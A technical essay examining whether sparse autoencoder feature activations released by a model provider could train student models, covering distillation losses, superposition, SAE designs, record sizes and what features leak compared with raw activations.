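# Sparse autoencoder feature activations as a training target for student models

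## Distillation, hidden states and sparse autoencoders

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on signals from another, the teacher. The signal is usually the teacher's output, but it can also be the teacher's hidden states, which are the long vectors of numbers a language model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) while working out its prediction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use SAEs to make hidden states readable.

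A provider could let outsiders see which features are active in its model while keeping the vectors and weights private. No published experiment seems to have tested, with a frontier model, whether someone else could train a model on those features and whether that model would learn as much as it would from the raw hidden states. The nearest precedent is *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025), in which a language model learns during pretraining to predict SAE features taken from another, already trained model. Any answer for frontier models is therefore an extrapolation from smaller or related experiments.

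### Text, logits and hidden states as training signals

The least demanding form of distillation uses only text, so the teacher's owner has to reveal only the model's answers. Kim and Rush applied it to machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They ran a large translation model over the training sentences, searched over several candidate translations of each, and kept the highest-scoring one they found. They then trained a smaller model on those translations as if they were correct. A student with half the layers and half the width roughly matched its teacher and translated ten times as fast.

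Text records one choice at each position. Behind that choice stands a score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit, which a function called the softmax turns into a probability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the probabilities of the wrong answers hold much of what a model has learned about how to generalise. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will make that mistake far more often than it mistakes the BMW for a carrot. Because such probabilities are tiny, they barely affect an ordinary training loss. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which flattens the distribution and brings the small values up. With teacher logits $v_i$ and student logits $z_i$,

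$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = T^2 \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big) = T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The 2015 paper uses cross-entropy instead. As Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which does not depend on the student. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from softened targets, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the weight of this loss relative to the ordinary loss on correct answers. At very high temperatures, the whole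 expression reduces to a squared difference between the two sets of logits, provided each set has mean zero.

On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the student's bias for that class, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set, although it had learned about them only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. To allow this kind of training, a language model's owner must reveal its scores across the vocabulary at every position. The simple form of the loss also requires the student to have the same vocabulary.

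A richer training signal did not produce better students in the translation experiments. Kim and Rush also trained students on the teacher's word-by-word probabilities. Those students did worse than the ones trained on its finished translations when translating from English to German, and about the same from Thai to English. Kim and Rush explain that a translator has to continue from its own earlier words, so getting whole sentences right matters more than getting each local distribution right. So even if a feature list holds more information per token than text does, a student wouldn't necessarily gain more from it.

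Distillation from hidden states goes further inside the teacher. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted to train students that were thinner than their teachers but had more layers, and found that matching outputs was not enough to get such networks to train well. They took the output of a middle layer of the teacher, which they called a hint, and asked a middle layer of the student to predict it. The two layers had different widths, so they added a learned projection $r$ from the student's width to the teacher's. Writing $h_T(x)$ and $h_S(x)$ for the two hidden states on input $x$, the hint loss is

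$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| h_T(x) - r\big(h_S(x)\big) \big\|^2.$$

Training had two stages. The first stage used the hint loss to train the student's lower layers and the projection together. The second dropped the projection and trained the whole student on the labels and the teacher's softened outputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a 19-layer student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy, while its teacher, with about 9 million parameters, reached 90.18%.

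Some of that advantage surely comes from the extra depth. A control experiment gives better evidence for the hints. When the first stage used class labels instead of the teacher's hidden state, the second stage failed to learn. Romero and colleagues also warn that a hint can constrain a student too much, and that this risk grows with the depth of the layer it is applied to. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) still uses hints to train a language model built from on-off spikes. A small network expands the student's features to the teacher's width, and training then penalises the squared difference. Hint training requires the teacher's owner to share a full vector for each token at each layer the student is to match.

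An SAE would let the owner reveal something else, namely the active features at each token with their strengths, and perhaps also the directions they stand for. (Readers of the SAE literature will meet the word distillation in another sense. For Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, it means picking out a small core of consistently useful features to reuse in new SAEs, with no student language model involved.)

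### The residual stream and superposition

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and the hidden state that matters most in a transformer is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for it. Every layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The raw activation is this vector at a chosen layer, before anyone decomposes it.

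The individual coordinates of a raw activation have no special meaning. Rotating the entire stream, and every matrix that connects to it to match, would give a model with exactly the same behaviour but different activation values. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 17 of the teacher to correspond to coordinate 17 of the student. This is partly why the projection in the hint loss is useful even between models of equal width.

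Directions may be better units than coordinates. A common hypothesis is that a model represents a property of its input as a direction in this space, and the strength of the property as the distance along that direction. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A model that tolerates a little overlap can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

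In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training tiny networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinearity can filter out most of the faint false readings, so superposition is useful only when features are sparse.

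It is less certain how well this describes real language models, as the toy-model authors acknowledge, but there are some signs that it does. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) used SAEs to estimate that the features of Pythia-410M, a small open model, would need between 1,065 and 1,186 dimensions at the three layers it measured, compared with the model's actual width of 1,024.

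### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition suggests a way of undoing itself. If each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large fixed set, then it should be possible to find the set by looking for directions that reconstruct many activations sparsely. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and identifies the task with sparse dictionary learning, an older problem in signal processing. An SAE solves it approximately with one layer in and one layer out. For an activation $x$ with $n$ dimensions and a dictionary of $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$,

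$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i .$$

The first equation, the encoder, gives $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The non-zero numbers, or strengths, form the sparse code together with their labels. The support is the set of labels alone. The second equation, the decoder, adds up the dictionary directions $d_i$, each weighted by its strength $f_i$. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the decoder fails to reproduce. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) explains that each feature has one direction in the encoder that detects it and one in the decoder that represents it, and that the two can differ.

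Training uses a large collection of activations from the language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \| x - \hat{x} \|^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where $S$ penalises codes that are not sparse and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and brevity. For a dictionary of fixed size, one generally comes at the expense of the other. A low loss isn't proof of a good dictionary either. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, simply by having a feature for every possible activation, and would tell nobody anything about the model's structure.

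The main designs differ in the function $\sigma$ and in the penalty. The original one uses the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and penalises the sum of the strengths, the L1 norm. That penalty is easy to train with, but it also lowers the strength of features that are rightly active, an effect called shrinkage. In the simplest case, with one feature whose true strength is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss $(1-f)^2 + f$ is smallest at $f = 1/2$.

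The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separates the decision whether a feature is active from the estimate of how active it is:

$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

The left factor, the gate, is a row of ones and zeros. The right factor gives the strengths, and the symbol between them denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, this design removed the shrinkage and typically needed half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction.

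Gao and colleagues adopted the TopK design, which drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs at each token and sets the others to zero, so $k$ fixes the number of active features in advance. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network, and OpenAI released a viewer for its features. This shows at least that a provider can build a very large dictionary for a then-frontier model.

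JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$ and passes the encoder's output through unchanged above it:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU SAEs penalize the number of active features without penalizing their strengths. This count changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for adjusting a feature's threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) instead estimates how the average loss over many activations would change as the threshold moves, using the activations that fall within a small window around it. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. A gated SAE that shares its weights between gate and strength is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE.

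The choice between these designs affects the student's training target. TopK gives every token the same number of active features, while the number varies with the other designs. An L1-trained dictionary also gives activation strengths that are systematically too low.

### A worked example

In this example, the activation has three dimensions, $x = (-0.8, -1.9, 1.0)$, and the dictionary has five features. To keep the arithmetic short, the biases are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The encoder therefore takes the dot product of $x$ with each feature's direction, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero.

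| Feature | Direction $d_i$ | $d_i \cdot x$ | Strength $f_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, −1) | −1.0 | 0 |

The sparse code is "feature 3 at 1.0, feature 4 at 2.0", and the support is {3, 4}. Decoding gives

$$\hat{x} = 1.0\,(0,0,1) + 2.0\,(-0.6,-0.8,0) = (-1.2, -1.6, 1.0),$$

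which leaves an error of $x - \hat{x} = (0.4, -0.3, 0)$. Its squared length is 0.25, against 5.25 for the activation, so the code misses a little under 5%.

That leftover could be noise, or it could be a sixth feature that the teacher uses and the dictionary lacks, with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and strength 0.5. Adding that feature would make the reconstruction exact. The error alone does not distinguish the two cases.

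On the same numbers, TopK with $k = 2$ gives the same code. With $k = 1$ it drops feature 3, and the missing share rises to about 24%. With an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.6$ and the five directions held fixed, the optimal strengths are 0.7 and 1.7 instead of 1.0 and 2.0. The support is still {3, 4}, but the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.43.

Interference appears when overlapping features are active together. If features 1 and 4 are both present in the teacher at strength 1, the activation is $(0.4, -0.8, 0)$. The directions of the two features partly cancel, and this encoder gives each a strength of only 0.4. The support is again correct, but the reconstruction now misses 36% of the squared length. A trained encoder can do better because its directions can differ from the decoder's, but it still has to separate five features using three numbers.

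### What the answer depends on

The sparse code in the example isn't compact, because it replaces three numbers with two labels and two strengths. The case for sparse codes depends on larger models, where the activation has thousands of dimensions and only a small part of a huge dictionary is active at any token.

"Feature 4" is an entry in the teacher's dictionary, and a student with a different width or training history has no such entry. The student could learn a projection from its own hidden state to the teacher's feature activations, much as a FitNet learns one to its teacher's hidden state. Experiments are needed to determine whether the student could then represent and use the same features.

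Reconstruction error and dictionary incompleteness can limit what the student learns. Training a student to reproduce the code in the table does not train it to represent the missing (0.4, −0.3, 0), which it would have to learn from text or logits, if at all. The size of the error is not a reliable guide to how much this matters, because the teacher's later layers may depend heavily on a direction that contributes little to the activation's length. The usual way to check is the splice test, which runs a model on its own SAE reconstructions and measures how much its predictions worsen.

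## What a feature record contains and how large it is

How much a student could learn from a teacher's features depends first on how much information about them the provider releases. This could range from a few feature descriptions for a whole passage to the SAE itself. No provider seems to offer a closed frontier model's features on text the user chooses, so the sizes in this section come from arithmetic and open models.

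### From descriptions to weights

The least detailed record a provider could give lists descriptions of the features active in a passage, but not where each was active. Another language model usually writes the descriptions. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) took 36,864 SAE features of SmolLM2, a small open model, and collected the 16 contexts in which each was most active. They asked GPT5-mini to describe each feature from its contexts. One feature responds to the verb "click" in software instructions. Several others have descriptions that are hard to tell apart, all about arrows, bullets and similar markers in menus and lists, so someone who sees only the descriptions can't always tell which feature was active.

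The support at each token removes that ambiguity because it lists features by number. A student's trainer would not need the descriptions, as long as each number refers to the same feature at every token. The provider could then add the features' strengths, and after that the codes for several layers. For these, it could use several SAEs or one crosscoder, a kind of SAE that has a single code for several layers.

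Short of releasing the teacher itself, the most a provider could give is the SAE's weights. If the teacher is closed, only the decoder would help outsiders, because they have no raw activations to put into the encoder.

### Existing interfaces

The largest public collection is on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform with SAEs from Google DeepMind, Alibaba, OpenAI and many independent researchers. Visitors can run their own text through a model and look up the features that respond most strongly, in the browser or through an API, and Neuronpedia also offers data exports. Its models include Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all with open weights. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids illegal use and abuse of other users but has no clause against training a model on the results.

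Google's SAE release for Gemma 3 is the largest for any single family of models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) published encoder and decoder weights for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries hold between about 16,000 and a million features, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a token, and the release includes crosscoders that cover four layers. The SAEs are licensed under CC-BY-4.0, which permits any use with attribution, including training. Gemma 3 has its own terms, which also matter because getting the features requires running the model.

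The interpretability startup Goodfire built a chat interface by connecting an SAE to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another open model, and describes it in *understanding and steering llama 3*. Goodfire's terms refer to a transfer of rights in the output to the user, but that doesn't settle whether the user may train another model on the output.

Outsiders have seen much less of closed models than of open ones. OpenAI's viewer for its GPT-4 SAE lets people browse stored examples for each feature, but it doesn't return the features of new text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a different tool that Anthropic has since developed. One language model puts an activation into words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from those words. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus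 4.6 before release, but the trained versions it published are for open models only. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. That access is for a chosen reviewer and doesn't provide a public source of training data.

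### The size of one token's record

Take an SAE with 65,536 features, of which 64 are active at each token, and a teacher whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. To identify one support among all possible ones takes

$$\log_2 \binom{65{,}536}{64} \approx 728 \text{ bits},$$

or 91 bytes. Writing out 64 labels of 16 bits each would take 1,024 bits. The difference arises because the order of the labels carries no information, and 64 labels have about $2^{296}$ possible orders. Strengths at 8 bits each add 512 bits, which brings the record to 1,240 bits, or 155 bytes. The raw activation at 16 bits per dimension takes 8,192 bytes, about 53 times as much.

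Recording a set of 64 features takes 728 bits if every set is equally likely. In practice, some features are far more common than others, and some tend to appear together, so a good compression program would need fewer bits.

The table below compares these sizes with the sizes of the teacher's outputs. The figures are based on 16 bits per logit and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so a token's label takes about 17 bits.

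| Record | Bytes per token | For a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | 2.1 | 2.1 GB |
| Top 20 logits with their labels | 83 | 83 GB |
| Support | 91 | 91 GB |
| Support and strengths | 155 | 155 GB |
| Support and strengths, four layers | 620 | 620 GB |
| Raw activation, one layer | 8,192 | 8.2 TB |
| Raw activations, four layers | 32,768 | 33 TB |
| All 128,000 logits | 256,000 | 256 TB |

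A crosscoder could shrink the four-layer record to about 415 bytes a token in total, assuming a million features with 150 active, the largest configuration in Gemma Scope 2. The SAE's weights need to be stored only once. For the dictionary above, the encoder and decoder together have about 537 million parameters, which take up 1.1 GB at 16 bits.

At a billion tokens, storage would rarely be a reason to choose features over raw activations, because the features fit on a laptop and one layer of raw activations fits on a single large hard disk. At a trillion tokens, the features take 155 terabytes and one layer of raw activations takes 8.2 petabytes, so the difference starts to matter. Google stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, according to a statement quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Much of that was presumably activations.

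None of these sizes measures how much a student would learn. *Beyond tokens* (2026) argues for letting models exchange hidden states instead of text, because a sampled token carries roughly 15 bits and one hidden state about 40,000. But anyone who had the text and the teacher's weights could compute a raw activation, and would gain nothing from receiving it. The activation may still be useful to a student's trainer, who lacks the weights.

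### Raw activations can be compressed too

The factor of 53 compares a compressed feature record with an uncompressed activation, but a provider could also round the raw activation. Four bits per dimension would reduce it to 2,048 bytes, 13 times the size of the feature record, and one bit per dimension would reduce it to 512 bytes, 3.3 times the size. Fitting it into 155 bytes would leave only 0.3 bits per dimension. Rounding each number separately cannot achieve that, so the provider would have to compress the vector as a whole. It could, for example, keep only the components along a few important directions, or describe the vector by entries from several learned codebooks, a method that takes 16 bytes per frame for speech embeddings. A fair experiment would give each method the same number of bytes and compare the resulting students.

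The measured savings from an SAE can depend heavily on the baseline. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) studies two models that handle both images and text and send each other hidden vectors. An SAE with four active features at each position shrank a message from 2,052 to 16 kilobytes, a factor of 128, while average accuracy on seven benchmarks went from 49.85% to 49.77%. However, only 18 of the message's 1,026 positions carry its content. Sending only those positions at 16 bits per number would take 18 kilobytes without an SAE, although Wu and Zhu did not test whether the receiver could fill in the rest. Only 50 of the SAE's 4,096 features were ever active. This could mean that the SAE trained badly, or that the messages vary little, in which case simpler methods might have compressed them just as well.

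### Sparse codes and short codes

An SAE's training loss counts active features, or something close to it, and does not count bits. The two can diverge, because an SAE with fewer active features usually needs a larger dictionary to reach the same accuracy, and labels from a larger dictionary are longer. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing SAEs by minimum description length instead, which means preferring the one that can send its activations in the fewest bits at a given accuracy. With $L_0$ active features out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, a token takes at most about

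$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}.$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this to an open SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active at a time. At 7 bits per strength, the code takes 1,405 bits a token, while GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation takes 5,376 bits at the same precision. The code is only 3.8 times smaller, and it is lossy, explaining 93% of the activation's variance. The ratio is far below the factor of 53 because GPT-2 is narrow and the comparison also rounds the raw activation.

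They also worked out the extreme case of one feature for every possible context of 128 tokens. By the formula, the label and strength of the single active feature would take about 2,000 bits, more than the ordinary SAE's whole code. (The paper prints 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies the label's length by the 7 bits of precision instead of adding them.)

A smaller example shows how reducing the number of active features can lengthen the code. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE that learns only these has an average of 0.20 active features per token, and an efficient code for which of them are active takes 0.94 bits. The SAE could also learn a third feature for tokens where both are present, and use the first two only when they occur alone. This would make the activations sparser, with an average of 0.19 active features, but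 would increase the description length to 0.95 bits when each feature is coded separately. If the two features appeared together on 9% of tokens, adding the third feature would shorten the code to about 0.60 bits.

A test on handwritten digits compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The one with the shortest code was also the easiest to interpret, with features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had features resembling whole digits from the dataset, and denser ones had small fragments.

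Later work suggests that this agreement does not hold in general. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) examines the effect of requiring each feature to represent a single concept. If two concepts often occur together, an SAE that may activate only a few features can reconstruct more accurately by merging them into one. When the best SAE under such a limit merges concepts, one that keeps them separate needs more active features to match its accuracy, or else has a larger error. The paper's estimates of these differences rest on simplifying assumptions, such as perpendicular concepts, and it measures length by the number of active features, not by bits. Still, the result suggests that a provider who chooses a dictionary for people to read will often not have the one that gives the shortest records.

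Other designs are better suited to compression. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts the bits for the code, the leftover error and the dictionary together. On DINOv3, an image model, dictionaries whose features are small blocks of directions needed fewer bits than ordinary SAEs at every dictionary width and sparsity compared. Blocks of two to four dimensions did best. *The Future is Sparse* (2025) describes an SAE for compressing embeddings in recommender systems. Unlike the usual interpretability design, it allows negative feature strengths, which helps it preserve the direction of the original vector.

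Compressing the model's hidden states directly, without features, can take even fewer bits. In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) compressed the hidden states of GPT-2 Small after its third block. Their method rounds each number to an integer, and a small network estimates how likely each integer is, so that likely integers take fewer bits. The training loss balances the number of bits against the quality of GPT-2's final predictions. At 150 bits a token, roughly a tenth of the SAE's 1,405, the predictions were as good as with uncompressed hidden states, which take 12,288 bits.

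The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE because it worked on layer 8, and de Andrade and colleagues found that deeper layers need more bits. Their training also seems to adjust GPT-2 along with the compressor, so GPT-2's hidden states may have become easier to compress than those of a fixed teacher. But a provider who cared only about size would probably not choose an SAE.

### Sparse logits as a rival

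The teacher's output probabilities can also be cut down to a few numbers per token, and researchers have tested this by training students. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) wanted to run the teacher once, store its predictions and train students on them. They estimated that the full set of probabilities for a trillion tokens, with Llama 3's vocabulary, would take up 128 petabytes. The obvious way to save space is to keep only the probabilities of the $K$ most likely tokens at each position.

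That saving distorts what the student learns. Write $t_j$ for the teacher's probability of token $j$, $p_j$ for the student's, and $z_j$ for the student's logit. When the loss covers only the kept tokens, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \Big(\sum_{i \in K} t_i\Big)\, p_j - t_j,$$

with $t_j$ set to zero for every token outside the kept set. The gradient vanishes when the student gives those tokens no probability and scales up the others to fill the gap. If the teacher gives two tokens 60% and 20% and spreads the remaining 20% over the rest of the vocabulary, a student trained on the top two learns 75%, 25% and nothing else. When a rare token turns out to be the correct continuation, the stored record does not contain it at all.

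Anshumann and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter students from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The student reached a loss of 2.81 without a teacher and 2.75 with the teacher's full probabilities. With only the top 12 tokens, its loss was 2.87, worse than with no teacher, and it needed the top 300 to reach 2.76. With 50 tokens kept, adding a single entry for all the leftover probability recovered 59% of the benefit of the full probabilities. The rest of the benefit seems to depend on which unlikely tokens the teacher gives some probability.

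Random sampling removes the bias that comes from storing only the most likely tokens. Anshumann and colleagues drew 50 tokens from the teacher's distribution at each position, allowing repeats, and stored how often each one came up. A token with a probability of 2% appears once in 50 draws on average, and less likely tokens still appear occasionally, so the stored shares and the gradients are correct in expectation.

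The 50 draws contained about 12 different tokens on average, and students trained on them reached the same loss, 2.75, as students trained on the full probabilities. For a student partway through training, the gradient from sampling was 4 degrees away from the gradient from the full probabilities, while the gradient from the top 12 tokens was 58 degrees away. The result also held at a larger scale, with a 3-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The loss was 2.35 with sampling, 2.34 with the full probabilities, 2.50 with the top 12 tokens and 2.37 without a teacher.

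Each stored token takes 24 bits, 17 for its label and 7 for its count, so the whole record is about 36 bytes. The feature record is more than four times as large, at 155 bytes. The extra size is justified only if a student can learn something from features that it doesn't learn from the output probabilities. The sampled record also doesn't require the provider to reveal logits. An outsider can get the same counts by making 50 separate next-token requests per context, as long as the provider samples from the unmodified distribution.

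Feature records can have a bias similar to that of the top-$K$ record. A provider might show only the ten strongest features at each token to keep a display readable, even when 64 are active. A student trained to treat every unlisted feature as zero would then learn that the weaker ones are absent. Collecting more tokens would not remove this bias, though the exact distortion would differ from the one in the logits because feature strengths do not have to add up to one.

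## What features reveal compared with raw activations

Leakage here means what a recipient can learn about the teacher's capabilities or internals. Capabilities leak if training on the signal makes a student better at some task. Internals leak if the recipient learns how the teacher is built, such as its width, some of its weights or the steps by which it reaches an answer. One can leak without the other. For example, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of a closed OpenAI model, but they argue that a competitor couldn't use the number to improve its own model.

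Either kind of leakage has to be measured against what the recipient could learn anyway. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit the explanations a model gives for its predictions. They define the marginal leakage of an explanation as

$$\Delta = M(\text{outputs and explanation}) - M(\text{outputs alone}),$$

where $M$ is the attacker's success and everything else stays the same. For SAE features, the baseline would be a student that gets the teacher's text, and perhaps its logits, but no features. Without such experiments on sparse codes, much of this section argues from the definitions of the two signals, and the experiments it draws on used other signals.

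### Why a code can't hold more than the activation

The encoder computes the sparse code $f$ from the raw activation $x$ and from nothing else. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then says that for any quantity $Y$,

$$I(f; Y) \le I(x; Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. $Y$ could be the teacher's next token, the right answer to a question or the value of one of the teacher's weights.

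The worked example in the first section shows how the code loses information. The activation there, $(-0.8, -1.9, 1.0)$, has the same code as its reconstruction, $(-1.2, -1.6, 1.0)$. Someone who has only the code can't tell the two vectors apart, though the teacher may predict different tokens for them if its later layers respond to the difference.

The inequality holds when the encoder is fixed and the codes and raw activations come from the same tokens. It does not cover the decoder or the feature descriptions, because these summarise many other activations that the provider used to train and label the dictionary. Someone with ten codes and the decoder may therefore know things about the teacher that someone with ten raw activations does not. Someone with raw activations for a billion tokens could train their own SAE, which would remove most of that advantage.

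### Why a student might still learn more from the code

Mutual information assumes a recipient with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the encrypted messages hold as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the recipient is able to use:

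$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g[X](Y)\big].$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without $X$. If the family contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, the data processing inequality can fail, so processing a signal can make more of its information usable.

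As a simple example of superposition, suppose one dimension of the teacher holds two features in opposite directions, like the pairs in the toy models described earlier. The activation is 1 when feature A is present, −1 when feature B is present and 0 when neither is. Each is present a quarter of the time, never together, and the recipient must predict whether either is present. The answer can be read from the activation, so the activation holds the full 1 bit. But suppose the recipient can use only logistic regression, whose predicted probability can only rise or only fall as the input increases. The correct answer is yes at both extremes and no in the middle, so the classifier can do no better than always predict 50%, and the usable information is 0 bits. A sparse code with separate strengths for A and B gives the same classifier the full bit, because it can add the two strengths.

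*Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about derived features in general, that they create no new information but can make existing information easier to use. The advantage depends on the learner, because a network with one hidden layer could extract the bit from the raw activation, given enough examples. Student language models are far more flexible than logistic regression, so features would probably help them learn from fewer examples rather than learn something they otherwise couldn't. Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the flexibility of the predictors, which favours signals that simple predictors can use.

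In all these cases the recipient studies the signal, but in distillation the student also has to predict it from text, so it matters how much of the signal the student can learn to predict. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, which they call epiplexity, from the part that looks random to that learner. For example, the seed of a good pseudorandom generator completely determines its output, yet no efficient learner can predict that output without the seed. They suggest the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss as a rough measure of epiplexity.

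Parts of a raw activation may well look random to a small student, even though the text and the teacher's weights determine them. A squared-error loss would still penalize errors in those parts, so the student might use capacity to fit them with little benefit. A sparse code removes some of them, but it also removes any useful information that the dictionary doesn't capture. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger. Even a higher epiplexity would not settle this, because, as Finzi and colleagues stress, it doesn't measure whether the extracted structure is relevant to a given task.

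### The two signals point by point

The table compares what a recipient could do with raw activations, with sparse codes plus the decoder, and with sparse codes alone. Its entries follow from the definitions, assuming the recipient has data for very many tokens.

| What the recipient is after | Raw activations | Codes with decoder | Codes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's width | The length of the vector | The length of each direction | No obvious way to find it |
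| The subspace the activations occupy | Measurable | Roughly the span of the dictionary | Hidden |
| New probes and SAEs | For anything the layer represents | Only for what the code keeps | Only for what the code keeps |
| One layer's computation | Can be fitted from input and output | Can be fitted with errors on both sides | Only a map between two lists of labels |
| The output matrix, given the logits | Recoverable at the final layer | Approximately recoverable | Only each feature's effect on the logits |

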